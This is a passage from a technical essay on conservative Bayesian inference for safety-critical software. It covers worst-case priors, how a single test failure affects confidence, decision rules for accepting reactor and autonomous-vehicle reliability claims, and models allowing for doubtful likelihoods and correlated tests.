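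Salako and Muhammad also count the demands required when the test includes failures. They keep the whole record after a fault is fixed and assume that the fix changed nothing. In this they follow Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious than restarting the count, as an engineer normally would. The totals below include the failed demands. The last two columns differ in the upper of the two points that divide the three intervals.

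| Failures | Uniform prior | Worst prior, divided at 10⁻⁴ | Worst prior, divided at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 256,362 |

With a dividing point of 10⁻⁴, supporting the claim takes ten times as many demands under the worst prior as under the uniform prior if there are no failures, but only a little over five times as many if there are nine. The failures give information about the pfd that the three stated probabilities do not, so the choice among priors consistent with those probabilities matters less.

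### When one failure leaves nothing

For the assessor who is 90% confident in a goal of 0.0001, a failure reduces the lowest confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 to zero. It stays at zero even if the system then handles a billion demands without failing.

As with claims about future demands, the cause is that the worst prior has the whole 90% at a pfd of exactly 0, which a failure rules out. Someone who was confident only because they believed the software had no faults would also have stated 90%.

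An assessor can prevent the collapse by stating that the pfd cannot be below some floor. The worst prior then puts the 90% at the floor, where a failure is very unlikely but still possible. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, a test with one failure takes 7,660 demands in all to reach 95% confidence, compared with 830 if there are no failures. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, it takes 14,557. Each further thousandfold reduction in the floor adds about 6,900 demands, and with a floor of zero no test is long enough.

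Zhao and colleagues set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ fatalities per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. After one fatality, an assessor using CBI needs 3.88 billion miles to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, while one using a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. A floor of 10⁻¹² would reduce the CBI figure to about 2.2 billion. After 43 fatalities and for a claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, CBI needs 78.9 billion miles and the uniform prior needs 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference on grounds of public safety, since CBI avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in a conventional prior. But much of the CBI mileage depends on a floor that few people could estimate to within a factor of a thousand, so an assessor should report how the answer changes with the floor.

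Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find a value of zero too conservative, and they call that reaction misguided. They are right that CBI can be only as conservative as the stated beliefs and the observations allow, so a zero means that the evidence is too weak to exclude a very bad system. Oddly, though, an assessor can keep some confidence after a failure only with evidence from before the test that the system was very reliable but not perfect. People who prepare safety cases seldom collect evidence of imperfection. It makes sense to decide on any floor before the test begins, because an assessor who first proposes one after a failure will seem to be trying to save the claim.

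### Conservative for one claim only

The worst prior depends on the question. Suppose the same assessor, who is 90% confident in a goal of 0.0001, sees the system pass 100 demands. The lowest confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 comes from a prior with the remaining 10% just above 0.001. The highest probability of failure on the next demand comes from a prior with that 10% at about 0.0104. The table shows the results of using each prior for both questions.

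| Location of the remaining 10% | Confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 | Probability that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.001 | 90.8% | 0.00018 |
| 0.0104 | 96.2% | 0.00049 |

If the regulator wants 95% confidence, an assessor who reused the second prior would accept a claim that should fail. One who reused the first would understate the probability of failure by a factor of more than two. Zhao and colleagues point out that all such errors are optimistic, because no prior in the set can give a more pessimistic answer to a question than the worst prior for that question.

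The worst prior can also change as data arrive. After 830 successes, the highest probability of failure on the next demand is 0.000147, and it comes from a prior that puts the doubtful 10% at about 0.0013. An assessor who kept the earlier prior, which puts that 10% at 0.0104, would get 0.000100, because 830 successes almost rule out a pfd that high.

Bishop and colleagues warn against a different shortcut, which errs towards pessimism. It takes the worst-case probability of failure on one demand and compounds it over many. Their assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005, so before any testing the worst-case probability of failure on one demand is 0.010495. Treating this as the pfd gives a 35% chance of surviving 100 demands, but the lowest chance consistent with the assessor's belief is 94%. The gap arises because the worst prior describes a 1% chance that the system always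 fails, and compounding turns this into a new 1% risk on every demand.

Multiplying the worst-case figures for two systems can greatly understate the risk that both fail. Bishop and colleagues say that an assessor can put the worst-case figure into a wider safety case and know that the result will be conservative. This is right if the risk to the plant is proportional to one system's pfd. But Sizewell B has both a software-based system and a simpler hardware one, and either can shut the reactor down. If an assessor held the same untested belief about each, multiplying the two figures would give a probability of about 0.00011 that both fail on the same demand. If the reasons for doubt are also the same for both systems, however, there could be a 1% chance that both always fail, which makes the worst case for the pair 0.01, about ninety times the product.

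Salako and Muhammad call conservatism "relative, not absolute" because it depends on the claim, the observations, the stated beliefs and the statistical model. Their paper *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) discusses a case in which the model made the difference. For an autonomous vehicle, Popov compared a CBI analysis that ignored the vehicle's different operating modes with an ordinary Bayesian analysis that included them, and the CBI results were sometimes more optimistic. CBI guarantees the worst value only among priors that use the same evidence and likelihood, so it doesn't protect against omissions from either.

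### Priors that nobody holds

Nobody believes that a system's pfd is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001. The higher value is especially suspicious because it comes from the regulator's claim and has nothing to do with the software. For some questions, the worst prior also changes with the test result, although a prior should describe opinion before the test. A critic can fairly ask why a regulator should reject a system because of an opinion that no one holds and that the analyst constructed after seeing the data.

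Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept much of this, agreeing that an assessor cannot choose to be this sceptical in advance, since the extreme scepticism depends on how the software behaves. They reply that the assessor could have held the worst prior, because it is consistent with everything the assessor stated, and that someone who had held it would now be justified in doubting the system. Salako and Zhao add that the assessor cannot rule out such beliefs without extra evidence. On this view, the worst prior works like a counterexample in mathematics. It proves that the stated beliefs and the test do not establish the claim, whether or not anyone believes it.

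*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) defends the dependence on data more broadly. Worst priors always depend on the data in a Bayesian sensitivity analysis, so anyone who dismisses them for that reason must also dismiss robust Bayesian analysis, which some critics would be content to do. A more direct answer for the reactor claim is that the timing makes no difference. As long as the system does not fail, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound has the same two points for a test of any length, so the assessor could write it down before the first demand. For other claims, the assessor can work out the worst value for every possible result and fix the rule for accepting the system before testing starts.

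A series of worst values does not show how any single person would learn from the test, because the prior changes from one value to the next. Bishop and colleagues' figure falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573 over 50 demands, but the first number comes from a prior that puts its doubtful 1% at a pfd of 1, and the second from a prior that puts it at about 0.02. Each number is only an upper limit on the pfd that people who share the stated belief could expect at that point.

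The point masses matter less than they seem to. With the two-point prior, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence has 99.0% confidence after 2,663 successes. With a smoother prior that spreads the 90% evenly between 0.00005 and 0.0001 and the other 10% evenly between 0.001 and 0.0015, the assessor would reach 99.5%, and narrower spreads would bring the result arbitrarily close to 99.0%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) avoids point masses for the pfd altogether. Its assessor supplies a complete continuous prior for the pfd and is unsure only about whether successive tests are independent. The worst prior still depends on the length of the test.

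A harder objection is that the assessor would reject the worst prior if asked. Bishop and colleagues suppose that an expert who stated one belief about a value y would, if questioned, add that every pfd between 0 and y is possible. This rules out the two-point prior but does not change the bound for a test of any given length, because a prior can give every value between 0 and y some probability and still have nearly all of its weight at y. To exclude such priors, the expert has to say how much probability lies below y.

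Putting a number on such a belief can shorten the test. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence in the goal can also show, perhaps from records of similar systems, that there is at most a 1% chance of a pfd between 0.001 and 0.002. The worst prior can then put only 1% of its probability just above 0.001 and must put the other 9% above 0.002, where a clean run is much less likely. Reaching 99% confidence takes 1,402 demands instead of 2,663, but the assessor has to defend the 1% to the regulator as well as the 90%.

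## Decision rules, and cases where the gap and the worst case disagree

A narrow gap does not make a claim acceptable, and a wide gap does not make it unacceptable. The prior densities β(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹, which statisticians call Beta(1, β), can produce both cases. With β = 1 the prior is uniform, and each increase of 1 in β has the same effect as one earlier success. An assessor who is unsure about β is therefore unsure how much of an earlier record to count. After n demands without failure, the posterior probability that the pfd is at most 0.001 is

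1 − 0.999ᵝ⁺ⁿ.

Suppose a system passes 500 demands in its own test, and an earlier version passed 49. If the assessor does not know how many of those 49 successes still count, β can be anything from 1 to 50, and the posterior probability lies between 0.394 and 0.423. The gap is only 0.029, so the choice of prior has little effect on the posterior probability. But a regulator who requires 0.95 has to reject the claim, because even the most favourable prior gives only 0.423.

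Now suppose the system passes 1,000 demands and the earlier version passed 1,999. With β from 1 to 2,000, the posterior probability lies between 0.633 and 0.950. A gap of 0.32 is far too wide for an analyst who wants to report a single figure. But if the system does a minor job and the regulator requires only 0.60, the claim meets the requirement under every prior in the set.

### When the two measures coincide

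When the best value is fixed, the gap and the worst value determine each other. In the basic CBI problem, where the assessor states only some confidence in a stricter goal, the best value is always 1, so the gap is 1 minus the worst value. The assessor who was 50% confident in the engineering goal had a worst value of 0.984, and so a gap of 0.016. Requiring 99% confidence from that assessor is the same as requiring a gap of at most 0.01.

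The same thing happens when the lower bound on a probability of failure is 0. For the two separately tested channels, 0.01 was both the gap and the worst value for the probability of a joint failure. With the Beta priors, however, both bounds rise as the system passes more demands, and the gap depends mainly on how much of the earlier record is in dispute.

### Accepting and rejecting as two actions

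Salako and Muhammad describe CBI as conditional gamma-maximin, treating the assessment as a choice between accepting and rejecting a claim. (Gamma often denotes the set of priors, and "conditional" means that the choice comes after the data.) For a bound on the pfd, if accepting has a utility of 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, and rejecting has a utility of t in both cases, then the expected utility of accepting is the posterior probability of the claim and that of rejecting is t. Gamma-maximin chooses the action whose lowest expected utility over the set of priors is higher. The assessor therefore accepts if the lower posterior probability is at least t, which makes t the acceptance threshold. For a claim about the next m demands, Salako and Muhammad use (1 − p)ᵐ as the utility of accepting and the smallest tolerable chance of success as the utility of rejecting.

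The threshold t reflects how much worse it is to accept a bad system than to reject a good one. Accepting a bad system loses t relative to rejecting it, and rejecting a good system gives up a gain of 1 − t. A wrong acceptance is therefore three times as bad as a wrong rejection at a threshold of 0.75, and 99 times as bad at 0.99.

The tutorial *Γ-Minimax* places this approach between ordinary Bayesian analysis and the older minimax approach, which guards against the worst possible state of the world. Gamma-maximin reduces to maximising expected utility when the set contains only one prior, and to comparing actions by their worst possible outcomes when it contains every prior.

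### Other rules for the same range

Gamma-maximin is one of several rules for acting on a set of priors. These rules lead to different decisions in the case with 1,000 demands if the regulator sets the threshold at 0.75. Gamma-maximin leads to rejection because the worst value, 0.633, is below the threshold.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available under the same prior. If the uniform prior is right, accepting is worse than rejecting by 0.75 − 0.633 = 0.117. If the prior with β = 2,000 is right, rejecting is worse than accepting by 0.950 − 0.75 = 0.200. Accepting therefore has the smaller maximum regret. In a choice of this kind, accepting is the minimax regret choice whenever the midpoint of the range, here about 0.79, reaches the threshold.

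Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best values. A weight of 1 on the worst value gives maximin, and a weight of one half gives the midpoint. At a threshold of 0.75, the assessor accepts if the weight on the worst value is at most about 0.63. The weight describes the assessor's attitude to uncertainty, so evidence about the system cannot determine it.

Three other rules can leave both actions open. Interval dominance discards an action if its highest expected utility is below another action's lowest. Maximality, which Walley favoured, discards an action if another is better under every prior. E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps the actions that are best under at least one prior. In this example, accepting is better if β is at least 386 and rejecting is better otherwise, so all three rules allow either action.

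The table gives the verdicts for the range from 0.633 to 0.950 at four thresholds.

| Rule | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Minimax regret | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Hurwicz, with weight 0.3 on the worst value | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Accept | Either | Either | Reject |

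### Whether the threshold lies inside the range

At thresholds of 0.60 and 0.96 the rules all agree, because every prior in the set supports the same action. An assessor should therefore also check whether the threshold lies between the two bounds. The gap alone does not show this, because it does not depend on the threshold. If the worst value is below the threshold, the assessor still has to check the best value to find out whether all the priors support rejecting the claim or only some do.

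A regulator has reason to treat these two situations differently. After 500 demands, with a required probability of 0.95, there is no need to settle how much of the earlier record to count, because no answer would change the decision. After 1,000 demands, with a required probability of 0.75, the claim passes if the assessor can justify counting at least 385 of the 1,999 earlier successes. If not, another 385 demands without failure would meet the threshold even under the uniform prior.

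The threshold can also lie inside a very narrow range. Suppose β is between 1 and 10 and the system passes 4,598 demands. The posterior probability is then between 0.98996 and 0.99005, so a regulator who requires 0.99 would accept under some of these priors and reject under others. This disagreement has little effect, however, because a threshold inside the range is at most half the gap from the nearer bound, so one of the two actions has a maximum regret of at most half the gap. Here that is less than 0.00005 on the scale where accepting a good system is worth 1 and accepting a bad one is worth 0. With the range from 0.633 to 0.950, it could be as much as 0.16. The gap therefore matters for a decision because it limits how much expected value can be lost through the choice of prior.

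### A third action

The rules that leave both actions open give different results once the regulator has more than two actions. Suppose a restricted licence, perhaps for operation at low power, is worth 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false. With the threshold at 0.75, the expected utilities at the ends of the range are as follows.

| Action | Uniform prior | Prior with β = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
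| Accept | 0.633 | 0.950 |
| Restricted licence | 0.661 | 0.868 |
| Reject | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Maximality keeps the restricted licence because it is better than accepting under the uniform prior and better than rejecting under the other prior, but E-admissibility discards it because it is not the best action under any prior. The restricted licence comes closest to being the best action when the posterior probability of the claim is 0.75. Accepting and rejecting are then both worth 0.75, and the restricted licence is worth 0.7375.

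Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the restricted licence, whose maximum regret is 0.089, compared with 0.117 for accepting and 0.200 for rejecting. On the sensitivity reading, one of the priors is correct, so the regulator knows that either accepting or rejecting would be better than the restricted licence, but not which. The restricted licence avoids a large mistake in either direction, which seems a good enough reason to choose it.

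The regulator would do slightly better than the restricted licence, whether or not the claim is true, by using a lottery to accept with probability 0.65 and otherwise reject. The lottery's expected value is 0.9125 if the claim is true and 0.2625 if it is false. Maximality would therefore also discard the restricted licence if lotteries were allowed, though few regulators would license a reactor this way. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that allowing lotteries does not always make the rules agree. If the set of probabilities lacks some of its boundary points, comparing actions in pairs can still fail to identify those that are best under some probability in the set.

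Gamma-maximin can also choose an action that is not optimal under any prior. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Interval dominance keeps five of the bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Gamma-maximin chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, which is not among the three E-admissible bets. Whatever the chance of heads, some other bet pays at least 2.4 on average, but which one depends on that chance.

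Troffaes points out that the three more permissive rules leave fewer options as beliefs become more definite, whereas gamma-maximin usually gives a single action even when the decision-maker knows nothing. A regulator who learns only that gamma-maximin rejects a system cannot tell whether the evidence is against the system or just incomplete.

Minimax regret has a different drawback, which is that adding a third action can change how it ranks the first two, even if nobody chooses the third. This happens because it compares each action with the best one available, and it violates a requirement of many theories of rational choice. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational person facing unknown probabilities should aim for robustness rather than avoid the uncertainty, and that robust choices legitimately depend on context.

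### Choosing a policy before the test

Before the test, the assessor can also choose a policy that specifies what to do after each possible result. With a single prior, the timing of the choice makes no difference, because the best policy consists of the best action after each result. Timing can matter when there is a set of priors, so an assessor may adopt a policy and then abandon it when the data arrive, even though the policy already covered that result.

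In the case with 1,000 demands, minimax regret reverses the assessor's plan if the threshold is 0.85. Rejecting the claim is then optimal under every prior in the set after any failure, so the assessor only has to decide what to do after a clean run. Before the test, planning to accept after a clean run has a maximum regret of 0.028, compared with 0.067 for never accepting, so the assessor plans to accept. After the clean run, accepting has a maximum regret of 0.217, compared with 0.100 for rejecting, so the assessor rejects.

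The reason is that under the uniform prior, which weighs most heavily against accepting, a clean run had only a 1 in 1,001 chance. Before the test, the regret from accepting under this prior is multiplied by that small chance and hardly counts, but after the clean run it counts in full.

Maximin avoids this particular reversal. Under any single prior, a policy of accepting only after a clean run is better than never accepting if the posterior probability after that run is above the threshold, and worse if it is below. The chance of a clean run affects the size of the difference between the two policies, but not which one is better. The policy therefore passes the worst-case check before the test exactly when the claim passes it after a clean run.

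Maximin can also be inconsistent when a policy accepts after several results. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers an official who must decide whether to introduce a programme after seeing data from a study elsewhere. The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The official also believes that the average effect in the target population is zero. Suppose the data indicate the right sign 90% of the time. Before the official sees the data, a plan to introduce the programme whatever the data show has an expected effect of zero under every prior, so it is no worse than doing nothing.

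The comparison changes if the official finds the worst case after each result. After a negative result, the worst prior puts the possible effects at −3 and 3, giving an expected effect of −2.4. After a positive result, the worst prior puts them at −1 and 1, giving an expected effect of 0.8. The average of the two expected effects is −0.8, so introducing the programme seems worse than doing nothing. But no single prior in the set gives both worst cases. Lim objects that the calculation uses beliefs the official does not hold, because combining the two worst cases violates the condition that the average effect is zero.

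The example depends on making the official choose one action for both results. If the choice can depend on the data, both approaches introduce the programme after a positive result and not after a negative one. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a case in which the disagreement remains. Someone must predict a quantity that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, after observing a signal whose relation to it is completely unknown. Before the signal, the best worst-case policy is to predict 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. But the person knows in advance that after either signal, the probability that the quantity is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the maximin choice will change to tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half of the time.

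Grünwald and Halpern explain the two answers as the best strategies in two games against an opponent who picks a distribution from the set. The policy is best if the opponent has to choose before the signal appears, and the coin toss is best if the opponent can wait for the signal. In the reactor test, the system's pfd doesn't change in response to the result, so the first game seems the better model. That is a reason to fix the acceptance rule before testing.

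The two approaches agree when the set of distributions is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of an allowed distribution for the data with an allowed posterior for each result. An analyst could make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this can discard useful information. In the prediction example, the enlarged set contains every possible distribution, so it no longer fixes the probability at 2/3.

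Lim derives a related condition for sets of priors that all give the data the same probabilities. Combining the posteriors from different results adds no new beliefs exactly when the priors disagree only about how probability is spread among values that the data cannot distinguish. The unrestricted priors for the joint failure of two separately tested channels satisfy this condition. Lim recommends the conditional rule only for such sets, and otherwise regards choosing a policy in advance as the benchmark. This result does not cover the Beta priors, because they give a clean run very different probabilities.

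Giacomini and colleagues note another advantage of choosing a policy in advance. Under standard conditions, the resulting policy is admissible, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for every value of the unknown and better for some. The conditional rule isn't guaranteed to be admissible, but it is much easier to compute because the analyst has to consider only the observed data.

The two methods can also give different estimates. *Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions* (Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues, 2009) reports an example by Betrò and Ruggeri in which an analyst estimates a chance of success from one trial under squared error loss. One prior is uniform, and the other is three times as dense below one half as above it. After a success, the posterior means are 2/3 and 5/9. The policy with the best worst case gives an estimate of 2/3, but the conditional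 rule gives 9/16.

### The case for and against maximin

The main argument for maximin is that, if the set contains the correct prior, every accepted claim meets the threshold and the assessor doesn't have to weight the priors. Maximin also has a foundation in the theory of choice. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) relates it to a theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived in 1989 from axioms about preferences.

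Grünwald and Halpern add that the rule is less pessimistic than many people think. Its choices often match those of an ordinary Bayesian whose prior is as spread out as the constraints allow, and few people would call such a prior pessimistic. The result for the reactor claim was similar, since the uniform prior was the worst of all priors whose density never rises.

A common objection to maximin is that it depends only on each action's worst case, and not on how much the assessor could have gained under other priors. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues give an example with three posterior distributions, with means of 0, 0.5 and 1 and variances of 10, 5 and 0.1. Under squared error loss, the first has the largest expected loss for any reasonable estimate because its variance is so large. Maximin therefore gives its mean, 0, as the estimate. If the third posterior is right, this raises the expected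 loss from 0.1 to 1.1, an increase of 1,000%. Minimax regret gives 0.5, which limits the increase to 250%. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues propose minimising the largest percentage increase instead. This gives an estimate of 10/11, for which the expected loss is never more than about 8% above the minimum.

The worst prior may also have predicted the data very badly. Giacomini and colleagues warn that such a prior can determine the decision, and mention keeping only priors that gave the data more than some minimum probability. In the case with 1,000 demands, the uniform prior gave the clean run a probability of about 0.001, while the prior with β = 2,000 gave it 0.67. If the assessor keeps only priors that gave the run at least half of 0.67, the lower value rises from 0.633 to 0.777, and the claim passes a threshold of 0.75. If the minimum is a tenth of 0.67, the lower value is 0.658 and the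 claim fails. The decision could therefore depend on the minimum, which the assessor would have to justify.

Maximin can also reject many good systems. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 has a 99.5% chance of handling the next 46 demands, which meets Salako and Muhammad's target of about 99%. It has a 63% chance of completing the 4,602 demands without failure required with a uniform prior, but less than a 1% chance of completing the 46,861 required with the worst prior.

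Engineers can extend the test after a failure, but Salako and Muhammad show that this may not help. If the upper of the two points that divide the assessor's three intervals is above about 0.00022, a single failure puts the target permanently out of reach, because under the worst prior the chance of handling 46 demands can rise only to its value at that point, which is below 0.99.

Part of the strictness comes from CBI giving rejection the same utility, t, whether the system is good or bad. A regulator could instead count a loss of t for accepting a bad system, a loss of 1 − t for rejecting a good one, and no loss for a correct decision. The two methods lead to the same decision with a single prior, but may not with a set of priors. Suppose the posterior probability that the system is good ranges from 0.633 to 0.950 across the set, and the threshold is 0.70. CBI rejects the system because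 0.633 is below the threshold. The largest expected loss is 0.7 × 0.367 = 0.257 from accepting and 0.3 × 0.950 = 0.285 from rejecting, so a regulator who minimises the worst expected loss accepts. A regulator who worries about keeping a good system out of service should therefore include that loss before applying the worst-case rule.

Experiments with artificial agents have measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from rewards and choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. The agents use infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research. Its update rule carries forward the value of outcomes that did not occur, in order to keep later choices consistent with earlier plans.

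In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two options, which gave a reward 70% and 30% of the time. In some worlds, the 70% option also carried a risk of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared the cautious agent, which did not assign a probability to being in such a risky world, with ordinary Bayesian agents that did. The table gives the median regret, which is the total expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

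| Share of worlds that were risky | Cautious agent | Bayesian agent with the correct share as its prior | Bayesian agent that assumed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Caution prevented large losses when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger, but it brought no benefit when that agent's prior was correct. In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian priors in these trials were either exactly right or almost completely wrong, so the results don't show how wrong a prior must be before caution does more good than harm.

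## Allowing for doubt about the likelihood

A set of priors does not protect against a wrong model of the data, because the analyst updates every prior in the set with the same likelihood. In the reactor test, the likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the demands are independent and that the test equipment detects every failure. If a fault in the equipment hides all failures, the system appears to pass all 4,602 demands whatever its pfd, so the test gives no information. An assessor who started with 50% confidence in the engineering goal can still guarantee only 50% confidence in the claim, but the calculation over the set of priors gives at least 98.4%.

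An assessor who uses a single likelihood is in effect certain about how test results depend on the pfd, however cautious they are about the pfd itself. Adding more priors for the pfd would not express doubt about the equipment, which could be faulty whatever the pfd is.

### Why sets of likelihoods are harder to use

According to Ruggeri, most work on robustness has dealt with priors because the prior was the controversial part of Bayesian statistics, the calculations are easier, and sets of likelihoods are hard to interpret.

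One difficulty is that changing the likelihood can change what the unknown θ means. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on θ, then θ is both their mean and their median. If they follow a Cauchy distribution centred on θ, then θ is only the median, because a Cauchy distribution has no mean. If the analyst instead starts with the normal distribution but allows each observation a 10% chance of coming from an arbitrary distribution, θ may be neither. An expert who supplied a prior for the mean has then said nothing definite about θ.

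The simplest set is a short list of models. Another is a family with an extra parameter, such as the one George Box and George Tiao proposed in 1962, which includes the normal distribution and versions with lighter or heavier tails. An analyst can also draw a lower and an upper curve around the likelihood function, as in a density-ratio class of priors. But a curve between these limits may not be the likelihood of any model, because a model must also give probabilities to the results that did not occur, and the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1 for every value of the unknown.

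Small errors also compound over a long test. If the probability of each success could be wrong by a factor of 1.001, the probability of 4,602 successes could be wrong by a factor of about 99. An error that large would almost cancel the test's evidence against a pfd of 0.001, since a perfect system is about 100 times as likely to pass as a system with that pfd.

### Two models for one measurement

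Ruggeri reports a comparison by Shyamalkumar (2000) that varies the prior and the likelihood together. The analyst takes one measurement x of an unknown θ. The measurement error follows either a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 or a Cauchy distribution with the same median and quartiles. The prior for θ is a standard normal distribution with 10% contamination from a distribution that is either arbitrary or symmetric with a single peak at zero. The table gives the range of the posterior mean.

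| Measurement | Likelihood | Arbitrary contamination | Symmetric, single-peaked contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal | 0.93–1.45 | 0.97–1.12 |
| 2 | Cauchy | 0.86–1.38 | 0.86–1.02 |
| 4 | Normal | 1.85–4.48 | 1.96–3.34 |
| 4 | Cauchy | 0.52–3.30 | 0.57–1.62 |
| 6 | Normal | 2.61–8.48 | 2.87–5.87 |
| 6 | Cauchy | 0.20–5.54 | 0.33–2.88 |

The choice of likelihood makes little difference after a measurement of 2, but after a measurement of 4 the two ranges for single-peaked contamination do not overlap. An analyst who considered only the normal likelihood would report a posterior mean of at least 1.96 for every prior in the set, while one who used the same priors with a Cauchy likelihood would report a posterior mean of at most 1.62.

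When x is 4, the normal likelihood without contamination puts the estimate at 2, halfway between the prior mean and the measurement. Large errors are much more common under the Cauchy likelihood, so a measurement this far from the prior mean is more likely to be a fluke, and the estimate is only 0.62. A heavy-tailed prior instead lets the estimate follow a surprising measurement. An analyst who gives both the prior and the likelihood heavy tails still has to decide which to doubt when they conflict.

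Under the uncontaminated prior, a measurement of 4 is about three times as likely with Cauchy errors as with normal ones. This is weak evidence for the Cauchy model, and an analyst with good reason to expect normal errors could reasonably keep the normal model.

### Neighbourhoods of the fitted model

An analyst may suspect that a model is wrong without being able to say how. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) start from the model's posterior instead of describing a set of likelihoods. They find the highest expected loss that each action could have under any distribution close to that posterior. The error could come from the prior, the likelihood or an approximation in the computation. They look only at the quantities that affect the loss, which keeps the method practical for models with many unknowns.

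They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig use for priors. If π₀ is the fitted posterior density and π is an alternative, the divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = ∫ π(θ) log(π(θ)/π₀(θ)) dθ.

The divergence is zero if the two densities are identical, and it becomes large if the alternative gives substantial probability to values that are very unlikely under the fitted posterior. The analyst chooses a limit C and keeps every distribution whose divergence from π₀ is at most C.

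The worst distribution within that limit has a simple form. Let L(θ) be the loss from an action. Maximising the expected loss subject to the limit is equivalent to maximising

(average of L under π) − KL(π‖π₀)/τ

for some positive number τ that depends on C. Apart from a constant, this expression equals −1/τ times the divergence of π from the distribution proportional to

π₀(θ) exp(τL(θ)).

A divergence cannot be negative, so the expression is largest when π equals that distribution. The worst case is therefore the fitted posterior with extra weight on values where the loss is high. A larger C allows a larger τ and a stronger shift.

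For the reactor claim, suppose that the fitted posterior comes from the uniform prior and gives 99% confidence after 4,602 successes. Let the loss from accepting be 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. The lowest confidence is then about 97.3% with C = 0.01, 92% with C = 0.1 and 64% with C = 1. A regulator who requires 95% could accept the claim if the right posterior is within a divergence of 0.041 from the fitted one.

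That figure is useful only if someone can judge whether 0.041 is large. In 2014, Watson and Holmes regarded the choice of C as an open problem. They suggested plotting the worst-case distribution to see whether it looks plausible, and increasing C no further than the point where 1% of the simulated posterior draws carry 99% of the weight. This limit would be far too loose for the reactor claim, which is false in 1% of the draws, because the lowest confidence at that limit would be 1%.

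The effect of a wrong model also depends on the question. In an example from Watson and Holmes, an analyst fits a normal distribution to data that come from an exponential one. With a large sample, this may hardly affect the estimate of the mean, but it can badly distort the estimated probability that a value falls in a particular interval. They also prove that the worst-case expected loss of an action initially rises with τ at a rate equal to the variance of its loss. In a fictitious decision about public funding for a vaccine, keeping the status quo had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its loss was more variable, so a small error in the model could be enough to reverse the choice.

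These neighbourhoods work best for small errors of an unknown kind. If faulty equipment hid every failure in the reactor test, the right posterior would be the uniform prior, which gives the claim a probability of 0.1%. The neighbourhood includes that posterior only if C is at least 4.59, and C = 4.61 already allows the claim to be certainly false. An assessor who has a specific doubt, such as whether the tests are independent, learns more by including that doubt in the model.

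### Tests that may be correlated

Salako and Zhao give good reasons to doubt independence. A sudden change in driving conditions could cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. To allow for this doubt, they use a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973.

The Klotz model has two unknowns. One is the pfd, p, which is the same for every demand. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. For the pfd to stay constant from one demand to the next, the probability that a failure follows a success must be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The probability of n successes in a row is then

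(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is larger than p, failures and successes both tend to cluster. If λ is smaller than p, a failure makes another failure on the next demand less likely. If λ is 1, the first result repeats forever, so the system passes the whole test with probability 1 − p, however long the test is.

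Clustering makes a failure-free run much weaker evidence. A system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing 4,602 independent demands. With λ = 0.5, the chance is 10%, and with λ = 0.9 it is 63%.

Besides the confidence in the engineering goal, the assessor states the probability φ₁ that λ is below p and the probability φ₂ that λ is above p. The remaining probability is the assessor's confidence in independence. These beliefs do not limit how strong the dependence could be, so under the worst prior it can be as strong as the model allows.

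Doubt about negative dependence hardly matters when the test has no failures. Since λ cannot be less than zero, it can be only slightly less than a tiny pfd. With a pfd of 0.0001, reducing λ to zero raises the chance that a failure follows a success only from 0.0001 to 0.00010001.

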